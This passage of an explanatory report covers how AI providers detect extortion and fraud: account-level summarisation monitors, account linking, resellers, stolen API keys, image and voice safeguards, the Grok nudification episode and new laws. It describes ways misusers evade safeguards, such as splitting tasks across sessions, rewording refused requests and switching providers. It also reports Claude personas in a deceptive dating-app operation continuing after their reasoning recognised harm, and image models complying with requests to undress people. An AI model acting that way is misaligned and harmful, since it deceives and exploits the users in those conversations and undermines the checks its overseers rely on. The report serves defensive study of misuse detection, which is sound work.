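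Anthropic began developing a classifier for operations like GTG-2002 after banning the accounts. It did not describe what the classifier scores, but the ransom notes suggest what it could look for. They named an organisation, listed what the sender had taken, set a price and a deadline, and listed who would otherwise receive the files, a combination found in few legitimate letters.

A threat in a prompt does not show whether the user is an extorter or a victim. A frightened teenager asking what to do may paste in the same words a sextorter typed. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. The ratio for extortion may differ, but a classifier based only on the presence of a threat would flag many people who need help.

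### The dating-app network

Some operations send prompts that contain nothing the model would refuse and nothing obvious for a classifier to flag. The Chinese app studio described earlier, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, advertised its dating apps as fully human, although Claude was behind most of the profiles.

The personas ran automatically. They had instructions never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. The software around them generated fake likes and profile visits, played recorded "video" when no real person was free, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

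The workers the studio hired for video calls also used AI. When a worker matched with a user, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies. The worker tapped one, which replaced any reply Claude was about to send. The studio paid workers for each message, video call and social media follow.

Anthropic says that no single exchange showed the deception or the money-making. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, where a persona stays in character and the customers know that they are talking to a machine. The advertising made this a deception, and Claude never saw it. Claude replied in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some with users who had mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, its reasoning recognised that something harmful was going on, but it carried on anyway. The exchanges therefore contained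 some clues, and a model that acted on its doubts would have caught some of these cases.

The total volume was a much better clue. All the chats together came to about two messages a second, day and night, over the two weeks that Anthropic examined. The rate per user was unremarkable, because 2.36 million messages spread over 25,000 or more users is at most 94 each, or fewer than seven a day, which is normal for two people who have matched on a dating app. Nobody can see the total from one conversation, and perhaps not from one account either, because the studio used many throwaway accounts and got much of its access through resellers. Anthropic says that its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts of this kind, so the way the studio got access may have given it away more than anything its personas wrote.

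A sextortion gang could use a text model for the early stages of its scheme and type the threats by hand. The provider would then see thousands of pleasant conversations and no extortion.

### Judging an account as a whole

Judging an account requires reading its activity, and no company has enough staff to read everything. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains Anthropic's method, in which a model summarises the traffic twice. They developed it for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer.

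The first summary covers one request and its reply. It cuts up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) down to a few hundred, and records what the user wanted, what happened and which languages they used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, which is used to write a second summary, usually of one user's activity. The second summary breaks the activity down by type, assesses the potential harm, assigns a harm tier and points to representative exchanges. Reviewers start with the accounts in the worrying tiers. If they agree that the summary looks bad, they read the exchanges it points to and a random sample of others.

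Sumers and colleagues use the example of a click farm, which cheats advertisers by clicking on their adverts. One request to click a button could be a software test, but thousands of them look like fraud. Sextortion should be similar. A single request to make a message sound more like a teenage girl is very weak evidence of it, but two hundred such requests, for messages to twenty boys at twenty schools, would be much stronger evidence.

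The method can also detect harms that its instructions don't name. For example, when Sumers and colleagues told the summariser to flag anything overtly harmful, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. This is an advantage over a classifier trained on known kinds of misuse, because extorters often change their stories.

The evidence that the technique works is encouraging but partial. Anthropic's own staff judged 96 per cent of the first-stage summaries, which each cover a single exchange, accurate enough to decide whether a use was harmful, and 98 per cent complete enough. The account-level summaries involve more inference and are harder to grade, although reviewers found them reliable in practice. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour that the team had found by February 2025 was some advertising spam. The published trial therefore shows that the summaries are faithful,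 but it does not show how many extorters the system would miss. Anthropic has since said that it also uses the technique against harmful cyber activity, but did not mention sextortion.

### Linking accounts to each other

A gang rarely works from one account. A provider can connect a gang's accounts by comparing details other than the conversations, such as the registration email, payment method, network address and hours of use.

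Anthropic traced the logins of one reseller, whose account had a randomly generated email address, to proxies (which hide where traffic comes from) that a banned account farm had also used. OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts involved in phishing. At least one was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI also found a group of Korean-language accounts that were active in the same narrow periods, each with a single technical job. An extortion gang might divide its work in much the same way, with one person on personas, another on translation and a third on payments.

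Providers' use of payment details and device data is less well documented. Anthropic describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts set up with disposable emails and virtual payment cards, so it can evidently see how accounts pay. It has probably compared cards between accounts, but neither company has described a match on a card or a device in its published cases.

These links vary in strength. Two accounts registered by a known phisher are probably connected. Anthropic also noticed that two police surveillance operations in China had used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, which routes many customers' traffic through shared servers. This is a reason to investigate, but thousands of unrelated people may use the same exit point.

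### Investigators and outside leads

Human investigators can use evidence that never passes through the model. Anthropic's team follows hacker forums, messaging channels and other companies' reports, and compares what it finds with activity on its own service. OpenAI linked a malware developer using its service to a criminal group partly through posts in the group's Telegram channel.

The case of the Cambodian fake police began with a lead from WhatsApp. The lead was probably useful because WhatsApp gets reports from victims, whereas OpenAI sees only what the scammers put into ChatGPT. OpenAI does not say what the lead contained or whether its own checks had already flagged any of the accounts. Starting from that lead, OpenAI connected the network's schemes to one another, then shared further indicators with other companies and the authorities.

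One company's action against scammers can also leave traces at another. After WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups of an earlier Cambodian operation, the scammers began generating messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. An investigator who knew about the bans could recognise those excuses at once. The scammers had also happened to send one of their mass text messages to an OpenAI investigator.

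### What investigators reconstructed from 832 accounts

The fullest published account of what an investigation can recover is about hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts, and the team chose those with enough detail to study. It summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of such techniques. It recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

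Several of those techniques belong to the early stages of data extortion. Of the 832 account holders, about 67 per cent had used Claude to write malware and 56 per cent to collect data from compromised computers. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and they had higher risk scores on average than the rest.

The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the harm done or possible. Guru and colleagues add these factors, whereas security teams usually multiply them. Suppose, for illustration, that each factor runs from 0 to 1 and an account scores 0.9 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0 for harm, because nobody has found a victim yet. Adding gives 1.8 out of 3, while multiplying gives 0. Adding suits extortion because the provider can often see somebody preparing a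 demand without learning who received it. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying an account is and cannot predict whether an attack will succeed.

The number of techniques people used was a poor guide to how dangerous they were. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, a number comparable to that of many medium-risk users. It differed from them in having built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help, which would not show up if each request were scored separately.

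The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also see more attackers using Claude inside networks the attackers have already broken into, and that access gives data extortionists their leverage.

The study covers cyber misuse, not sextortion, and does not report how many of the 832 demanded a ransom. All of them had been caught, so the study cannot show how many others Anthropic missed. Investigators would probably recover much less from a sextorter's account. Four in five of the hackers used Claude Code, which runs commands itself, so their accounts record much of the attack. A sextorter who uses a chatbot to translate leaves one side of a conversation, or a few lines of it.

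### Signals that could point to extortion

The table sorts the candidate signals into content (the text itself), behaviour (what the account does over time) and infrastructure (how the user gets access, and what outsiders know). "Documented" means a provider has described the pattern in a real case, though not necessarily one of extortion. "Inferred" means a provider could plausibly see the pattern, but it does not appear in the cases described here.

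| Group | Signal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A demand joined to a threat of exposure and a named target | Documented in data extortion; inferred for sextortion |
| Content | Stolen records sorted by how much pressure they would put on a victim | Documented in data extortion |
| Content | Forged police or legal notices | Documented in the Cambodian case |
| Content | A persona of the target's own age who steers the chat towards intimate pictures | Inferred |
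| Behaviour | Many personas run by one account or group | Documented in fraud and in the Cambodian case |
| Behaviour | Strangers' messages pasted in, with a request to reply in character | Documented in fraud |
| Behaviour | The same threat in many languages | Inferred, though scammers' use of translation is documented |
| Behaviour | Refused requests that come back reworded | Documented in surveillance; its use as a warning sign is inferred |
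| Infrastructure | Accounts that share proxies or other servers | Documented in several kinds of misuse |
| Infrastructure | A registration email known from outside reports | Documented in hacking |
| Infrastructure | Accounts that share a payment card or device | Inferred |
| Infrastructure | A lead from another company | Documented in the Cambodian case |
| Infrastructure | A customer's API key suddenly used for unfamiliar work | Inferred |

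Signals in the content of prompts are the most specific, but they tend to come late. By the time someone asks a model to write a ransom note, the victim's files are already gone. In sextortion cases, these signals may never appear.

Behaviour shows up sooner, while the victim can still get away, but it has more innocent explanations. Novelists and game studios keep many personas, and some people paste in a stranger's message because they are nervous about dating or don't speak the language well. No single behaviour in the table would therefore justify a ban. A ban could be justified for a group of accounts that shares a proxy, poses as a dozen young women and records what each target can afford.

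### Work split across sessions

Every check above works better when one person's activity stays in one place, but the people providers most want to catch often spread theirs out, sometimes on purpose.

Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that used it to build phishing pages and spyware. Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent in later sessions, when the group split the work into smaller tasks. A weapons group in Yemen also divided its work so that no session showed the whole purpose. Account-level summaries are meant to detect this, and they can if the sessions belong to the same account or the provider has linked the accounts.

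Splitting may matter less in sextortion, where the work comes in small, innocent pieces to begin with.

### Resellers and apps

A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, often to people in countries that the provider doesn't serve. The provider sees all of the reseller's customers as one customer, or as a changing set of fake ones. One reseller that Anthropic investigated had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A summary of that account would describe one very active person with unrelated interests. That mix of interests is a good sign that the account belongs to a reseller, but it doesn't show which of the customers is breaking the law.

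Some users do not know which model they are using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days without their knowledge. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, about what a casual subscriber might send. Someone who asked Kimi for a threatening letter in those ten days might have got it from Claude, and Anthropic would not have known who they were.

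Legitimate apps also stand between the provider and the person typing. Anthropic advises businesses that build on Claude to store an ID with each API call, and to consider assigning one to each user so that they can trace violations to an individual. An app that does this can remove an extorter and keep its other customers. But per-user IDs are only a suggestion, and a reseller whose customers pay for anonymity has a strong reason to ignore it.

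### Stolen keys

Stolen API keys are a worse problem than resellers because the owner of the key is a real customer with a good record. According to Anthropic, a thief gains something to sell, computing power at somebody else's expense, and cover. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using software designed to blend its requests into the owners' normal traffic. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In all these cases the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic.

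Companies can compare an account's activity with its usual pattern, and Anthropic says it looks for unusual spikes. That should work well when a stolen key belongs to, say, a hotel chain whose customer-service bot has never written code, but badly when it belongs to a software company that already sends Claude large amounts of code at all hours. Cutting off the key stops the thief but also shuts down whatever the owner built on it.

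Identity checks would expose some offenders, since extorters have good reason to hide their names. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. These checks don't stop someone using a stolen key, because the key's owner would pass. Determined criminals can also get past identity checks. The Russian-speaking criminal GTG-50020 had an automated system for creating verified accounts on currency exchanges and online marketplaces.

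Bans are often temporary. OpenAI finds that large scam centres very often try to start again with some changes to their behaviour. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that was giving virologists covert access to Claude. Its operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

### Several providers at once

OpenAI says that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one model. The dating-app studio took its conversations from Claude, the replies suggested to its workers from another company's model and its profile pictures from a third. The virologists' platform sent a competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's classifiers cannot flag a request that never reaches them, and the competitor sees the sensitive request without the rest of the work. An extorter could split requests the same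 way without planning to, by switching to another chatbot whenever one refuses.

No provider can reconstruct such a scheme from its own records alone, so providers rely heavily on what other companies tell them. Companies share information privately, as OpenAI and WhatsApp did, and through public reports. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a propaganda operation, and after reading Anthropic's report, OpenAI linked the operation to people it had banned the year before.

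## What image and voice generators can check

A company that runs an image generator can decide whether to refuse a request more easily than one whose chatbot is asked to translate compliments. A request to undress the woman in an uploaded photo is wrong whoever sends it. Ding et al. (2026) classify making such a picture without consent as image-based sexual abuse in its own right, so the provider can refuse without knowing whether the user wants money, revenge or amusement.

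The provider still needs to know whether the person in the photo agreed to the edit. Some people edit pictures of themselves, and a generator can't identify its user.

Other fabricated pictures are harder to judge than nudes. A virtual kidnapper wants a picture of someone's daughter looking frightened in a bare room, and a film student might ask for much the same thing, so judging the request again depends on knowing the motive.

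### Matching uploads against known images

A provider can check an uploaded file before the model processes it. Hash matching, the method Amazon used on its training data, compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The fingerprint might be 256 ones and zeros that record the picture's broad pattern of light and dark. A resized copy's fingerprint might differ from the original's in a few positions, and an unrelated picture's in about half, so the provider sets the cut-off for a match between the two.

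Amazon has now reported that 99.60 per cent of the images and videos flagged under its loose cut-off were false positives. Its staff confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 suspected images and videos in its 2025 reports to NCMEC, and it withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports. The scan covered billions of files, so it wrongly flagged at most about one in 1,800, but genuine abuse images were so rare that false positives far outnumbered them. Amazon's photo-storage service, where people check each match, reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts that year.

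Hash matching does little to prevent fake nudes because it finds only images that are already on a list, and an extorter usually starts from a holiday or profile photo that isn't. It is more useful against people who feed existing abuse images into a generator, a group that accounts for far more of NCMEC's 2025 reports.

Fingerprints become useful again once a fake exists. According to Digital Watch, British ministers want an intimate image removed from every platform once a victim flags it, and later uploads blocked by hash matching or something similar. That would stop an extorter from reposting the same fake, but not from posting a new one, which would have a different fingerprint.

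### Recognising the person in the picture

Providers need classifiers to check pictures that are not on any list. One can estimate whether a picture shows nudity, another how old the person looks, and a third whether two pictures show the same face. A provider learns much more from all three than from any one, because a nudity classifier alone would flag life drawings and pictures that adults make of themselves, and a face classifier alone would flag every ordinary portrait.

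Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) make this argument in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (non-consensual intimate imagery), a paper for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits algorithms. They say a check has to establish that the person in the upload is still recognisable in the result, because people also make explicit pictures consensually. Face-matching software can do this by turning each face into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, much as a speaker encoder compares voices. It doesn't need to know who the person is or keep a database of faces, because both pictures belong to the same request.

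A provider should block any sexual image of a person who looks like a child, even if the face isn't real or anyone has consented. Software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so a cautious provider also has to block some sexual images of adults.

None of these classifiers can detect whether the person pictured has consented. Most general-purpose services could avoid the problem by refusing to undress anybody in an uploaded photo, though they would also turn away the few people who want such a picture of themselves.

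### Refusing the edit

A filter can check the request before the model generates anything, and a classifier can check the finished picture before the user sees it. Providers need both, because people can ask for an indecent picture in innocent words. Providers can also train the model to refuse, or remove sexual images from the training data so that the model draws nudes badly.

Testing these refusals is legally difficult because the surest way to find out whether a generator will produce child abuse imagery is to ask it to, and if it complies, the test has created illegal material. The Internet Watch Foundation has welcomed a British measure that lets designated bodies like itself test AI models. The EU's new rules, described below, allow for such testing where national law permits it.

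### The dispute over Grok

On 29 December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X got a feature that let them alter real photos with Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, according to Newswav. They could remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them, which is rarely possible with an image generator.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With help from AI, it judged 12,995 (65 per cent) to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That rate implies about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) puts the group's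 figure for sexualised images of children at 23,000.

The New York Times made its own estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The campaign group estimated almost two million over 11 days, so both estimates come to roughly 200,000 a day.

With 20,000 images in the sample, sampling error could shift the three-million total by only about 30,000 either way. The total depends much more on the definition of "sexualised", which covers bikinis as well as nudity. The figure for children is less certain, since 23,000 in 4.6 million corresponds to about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

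X restricted Grok's image editing to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January. Only the second change addressed what Grok would draw. Linking edits to a payment might deter an extorter, but it does nothing else for the person in the photo. The Star also reported that people without a subscription could still use Grok to undress people in photos.

The campaign group's count ends the day before the first restriction, so it doesn't measure how much either change helped. A fair test would repeat the sampling after 14 January with the same definition of "sexualised".

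X blamed users for what they had asked Grok to do, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. That excuse has some merit for a translation tool but much less for Grok, which received both the photo and the instruction to undress the person in it. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that investigations into X began almost immediately.

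Nobody has shown how many of Grok's images were used for extortion, and committed offenders may have avoided Grok. In January 2026, Internet Watch Foundation analysts saw an offender share 16 images on a dark-web forum and say they came from Grok. Three met the legal definition of child abuse imagery, but the analysts could not verify their source. Most other users on such forums did not want to use Grok, because asking a large public service for such material risked identification and arrest. A provider that keeps records can therefore deter people it never catches, though some will move to unmonitored tools.

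### Marks that show a picture is synthetic

When a provider releases a picture, it can add a provenance mark, such as a watermark or a signed label. A watermark is a faint pattern in the image itself, which a matching detector can find. A signed label is attached to the file and names the system that made the picture, with a digital signature that exposes tampering. Amazon's own image models put an invisible watermark in every picture, which people can check with a tool the company offers. By default, the models also attach labels that follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

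If a fake image carried a mark, a boy threatened with it could prove to his parents or his school that it was synthetic. Police could also learn from the mark which company to ask about the account that generated the image.

All this depends on the mark reaching the victim. A label is lost when an app saves a copy without it or when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark tends to last longer because it is part of the picture, but heavy compression can weaken it. The Internet Watch Foundation says abuse images sometimes still carry details of the software that made them, though offenders can often strip these out. Its analysts record an image as AI-made only if the source or these details show it, so its count of AI images may be too low.

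A missing mark is very weak evidence at present that a picture is real. If, for illustration, half of the nudes extorters send are fake and one fake in ten carries a readable mark, finding no mark lowers the chance that a picture is fake only from 50 to 47 per cent. If nine fakes in ten carried a mark, finding none would lower it to 9 per cent. Wider marking would help most victims, but the few whose extorters used a tool that doesn't mark its images would find it harder to convince anybody that the pictures are fake.

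Those victims may have better evidence in their own photos. Comparing the fake with the clothed photo the extortionist started from can show where the face and pose came from.

According to Faisal (2026), *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, EU law has required providers to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form since 2 December 2026, even if their systems were on the market before August. This should make marks much more common on pictures from mainstream generators, but a service that exists to make illegal pictures has little reason to comply.

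### Proof that a speaker agreed

Voice-cloning companies can check consent more directly than image generators, because they can ask the speaker to read a sentence the company chooses. A virtual kidnapper who has only a holiday video of a girl can't get her to read it.

Few companies asked for this in March 2025, when Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, assessed six of them. It concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The table combines details from NBC Miami, Claburn in The Register and Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*.

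| Company | Proof that the speaker agreed | What the user had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box | Name and email address |
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box | A fee to clone a voice |
| Resemble AI | A live recording, though the testers easily got round this | More than a name and email address |
| Descript | A specific spoken statement of consent | Name and email address |

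Biometric Update counts five companies with easily bypassed safeguards, presumably because it includes Resemble AI. Only Descript's check was somewhat effective. Making users tick a box may help a company in court, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to commit extortion.

Consumer Reports recommended that companies require a unique spoken statement and watermark their audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). People who have lost their voices to illness and want to rebuild them from old recordings could not give such a statement, so they would need another way to prove who they are.

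The assessment is more than 18 months old, and companies can change their sign-up rules quickly. ElevenLabs was already working with the deepfake detection company Reality Defender when the findings came out. The biggest change since then is probably the EU's legal duty to mark synthetic content, which covers sound as well as pictures. No comparable rule requires a company to get the speaker's consent before cloning a voice for ordinary speech.

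Some companies also refuse to clone particular voices. Their software compares each uploaded voice with a list and rejects any that are too similar. ElevenLabs introduced such a list for leading election candidates in 2024. Companies could add chief executives, whose voices feature in the largest frauds, but they can't list every teenager whose parents might receive a ransom call, because they would need a recording of each one. Loose matching would also reject innocent people who sound like someone on the list.

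A company can trace a clip back to the account that made it if the company keeps records of its output or watermarks that output. In January 2024, ElevenLabs banned the account blamed for a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary.

A ransom call is harder to trace because the family rarely records it. Even when they do, the phone line removes part of the sound, possibly including the watermark. If the company does find the account that generated the voice, its holder may have given only a name and an email address, and both may be false.

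### Services and models that run no checks

These checks work only if a company wants to run them, and nudification services make money from the edit that other companies refuse. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, uploaded a photorealistic picture to ten of these services. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The main safeguard seemed to be a box where users confirmed that they had consent.

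Mantzarlis used a picture of a woman who did not exist, to avoid using anybody's photo without permission. The test therefore can't prove that the services would have undressed a real person, though it is hard to see what would have stopped them. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either a full view of how these sites process uploads or a legal way to test them with photos donated for the purpose.

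At least two of the sites sent pictures to a model they labelled as open-weight and from the Chinese company Alibaba. A service like this can take another developer's model, leave out the safeguards and charge for access.

The underlying capability is easy to find on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The site hosts demos called Spaces that visitors can use in a browser without installing anything. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that seven of nine top image-editing models on the site complied with one plain request to undress a person, made without any attempt to trick them.

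The researchers also reviewed nearly 500 Hugging Face Spaces. Only 3 per cent showed evidence of checking their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded, according to a letter to the company from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Hugging Face's rules already forbade non-consensual sexual imagery. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), who wrote the audit, caution that a language model judged some of the results and that they did not examine private Spaces.

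The team then set up its own image-editing Spaces to see what people would ask for. Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 73 per cent of the requests were sexual, overwhelmingly aimed at women, and that up to 4.5 per cent targeted children. The Next Web notes that the researchers had not advertised the tool for adult use. A provider offering unrestricted photo editing should therefore expect this kind of use, though it is unclear from the requests how many users meant to blackmail anybody.

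Hugging Face could check much of this itself, since the demos, called Spaces, run on its site. AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tested Spaces and identified those that could make such images. Nobody can apply the same test to a model that a user has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a study of two popular repositories, found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to imitate particular people, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 per cent of them targeted women. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, because one person may download many models and never use them.

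Removing the files from one website doesn't remove them from others. After pressure from payment companies led one host to ban models of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Nudification sites also rely on ordinary businesses. Mantzarlis found them using Cloudflare and Google, and found adverts on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites.

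### What the law requires

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, or to threaten to publish them for extortion. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but this helps only after publication, when a sextortion victim may already have paid. No federal law banned nudification tools themselves when the Internet Watch Foundation reviewed the law in early 2026.

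Britain now also requires removal within 48 hours, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025 the government committed to banning the supply of nudification tools, and The Next Web reported in July that it planned a ban by the end of 2026. The government has also proposed making it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model built to produce child abuse images. For websites outside the reach of British law, ministers plan guidance asking internet providers to block access, Digital Watch reports.

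The EU has gone furthest against the tools. Euronews (2026) quotes an MEP who helped steer the ban through the European Parliament and saw a gap in the law, which had covered deepfakes only indirectly, through privacy and transparency rules. The amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and its ban on these systems has applied since 2 December.

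The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars companies from offering AI systems intended to make child abuse material or realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. It also bars them from offering a general-purpose system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list measures that could count as reasonable safeguards, including refusal training, content filters and ways of detecting abuse. A system made for intimate pictures needs a reliable way to collect proof of consent, and a ticked box is unlikely to be enough.

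The ban leaves out some pictures that would be useful to an extorter. It covers exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, so it would not have covered many of Grok's bikini edits. It covers voices only in sexual material, so a cloned scream in a ransom call would have to be dealt with under other laws. The AI Act's rules for users don't cover purely personal use, so it is doubtful whether they would apply to a lone blackmailer, though criminal law can. Under the recitals, developers of open-source models are expected to make only those corrections that are reasonable given how they distributed the model, and they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

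Nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the day the EU's ban began. Mantzarlis reports that they had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) says the tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline. Checking on the first day is a harsh test of the ban, because regulators had hardly had time to open a case.

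Penalties can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but regulators have to find the company before they can collect. The European Commission has already asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to have a legal duty to check whom they serve. Those companies are easier to find than the people who run the sites, and the sites can't easily do without them. But these checks wouldn't stop an extorter who already has a model on a laptop, because they don't need any of those services.

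## False alarms, human review and reporting

Extorters make up a tiny share of the people who use a chatbot or an image generator, so a detector can be right about almost every user and still flag mostly innocent people. How often that happens depends largely on the base rate (the share of all users who are extorters) and the false-positive rate (the share of innocent users whom the detector flags). Before it acts, a provider most needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged users who are extorters.

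### Why most flagged users are innocent

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them run by extorters. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the extorters and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everybody else. It therefore flags 90 extorters and about 5,000 innocent people, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to extorters, is 1.8 per cent. If the company banned every flagged account, it would shut out about 55 innocent people for every extorter.

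If a closer check of the flagged accounts confirms 80 per cent of the extorters and wrongly confirms only 2 per cent of the innocent people, 72 extorters and about 100 innocent people remain flagged, and precision rises sharply to 42 per cent. The service has then missed 28 extorters, ten at the detector and 18 at the closer check.

For a base rate *b*, a detector that catches a share *s* of offenders and has a false-positive rate *f* has:

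precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The table keeps the error rates in the example and changes only the number of extorters.

| Extorters per million accounts | Precision of the detector alone | Precision after the closer check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 65% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 88% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 7% |

No provider has published a base rate for extortion, so nobody outside the companies can tell which row is closest to the truth.

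Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching the last few extorters. Halving the false-positive rate in the example would raise the detector's precision from 1.8 to 3.5 per cent, while catching all 100 extorters would raise it only to 2.0 per cent.

The formula also explains why a tip from another company is so useful. If a tip narrowed the search to 1,000 accounts that included all 100 extorters, the same detector would flag 90 of them and four or five innocent people, a precision of about 95 per cent. Precision rises because the base rate in this smaller group is a thousand times higher.

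The 42 per cent figure assumes that the closer check uses different evidence from the detector. A reviewer who reads only the paragraph that set off the alarm may well make the same mistake. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of the innocent accounts instead of 2 per cent, about 1,000 of them would still be flagged along with the 72 extorters, and precision would be 7 per cent. Reviewers therefore need to see the account's history as well as the flagged message.

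Real monitors perform poorly even on far more common misconduct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by a language model, calculates precision at a base rate of 8 per cent, roughly the share of malicious queries in real chatbot traffic. To pass, a monitor had to catch at least three-quarters of the bad cases with a precision of at least 70 per cent. None of the tested models met both requirements. A monitor that only just passed would wrongly flag about 2.8 per cent of innocent cases. At one offender in 10,000, its precision would be about 0.3 per cent.

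### Innocent users who look like extorters

Most of the 5,000 false alarms in the example would involve people who deal with threats in their work or personal lives, and the largest such group is probably victims.

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. This ratio counts uses rather than people, and a scammer may send requests all day while a worried target asks only once. If each scammer made 50 requests for every one a target made, a three-to-one ratio of requests would mean 150 targets per scammer. If extortion followed the same pattern, there would be 15,000 people asking about threats for the example's 100 extorters, and a detector that flagged a third of those people would produce all 5,000 of the example's false alarms.

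Providers can often distinguish victims from extorters by what they ask for. People who have received a threat usually ask whether it is real or what to do, while people who intend to send one ask for better wording. The difference is smaller when a victim wants help writing a reply, because the model then has to write to the extorter in the victim's voice.

Novelists and screenwriters ask models to write threats, sometimes with a demand and deadline. Their accounts also tend to contain the rest of the story, with the same characters over weeks and no real person's phone number or photographs. Police trainers who write role-play scripts are harder to recognise, because a useful script is short and realistic and has no plot.

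Content moderators may look more suspicious as a provider reads more of their activity. A moderator might paste in hundreds of strangers' threats in a dozen languages, which across the whole account looks much like a gang's output. Security staff can also look suspicious because they write fake phishing emails to test their colleagues and, after a real attack, paste in ransom notes and lists of stolen files.

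Debt collectors' letters come closest to extortion in their wording. They name a real person, set a sum and a deadline, and describe what will happen if the person doesn't pay. The difference is that the person owes the money and the threatened step is lawful, but a provider can't confirm either from the letter.

A provider can't safely exempt people just because they state a legitimate purpose. The criminal in the GTG-2002 case had claimed to be doing authorised security testing. A stated purpose is useful evidence only when the rest of the account's activity supports it.

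### Published error rates

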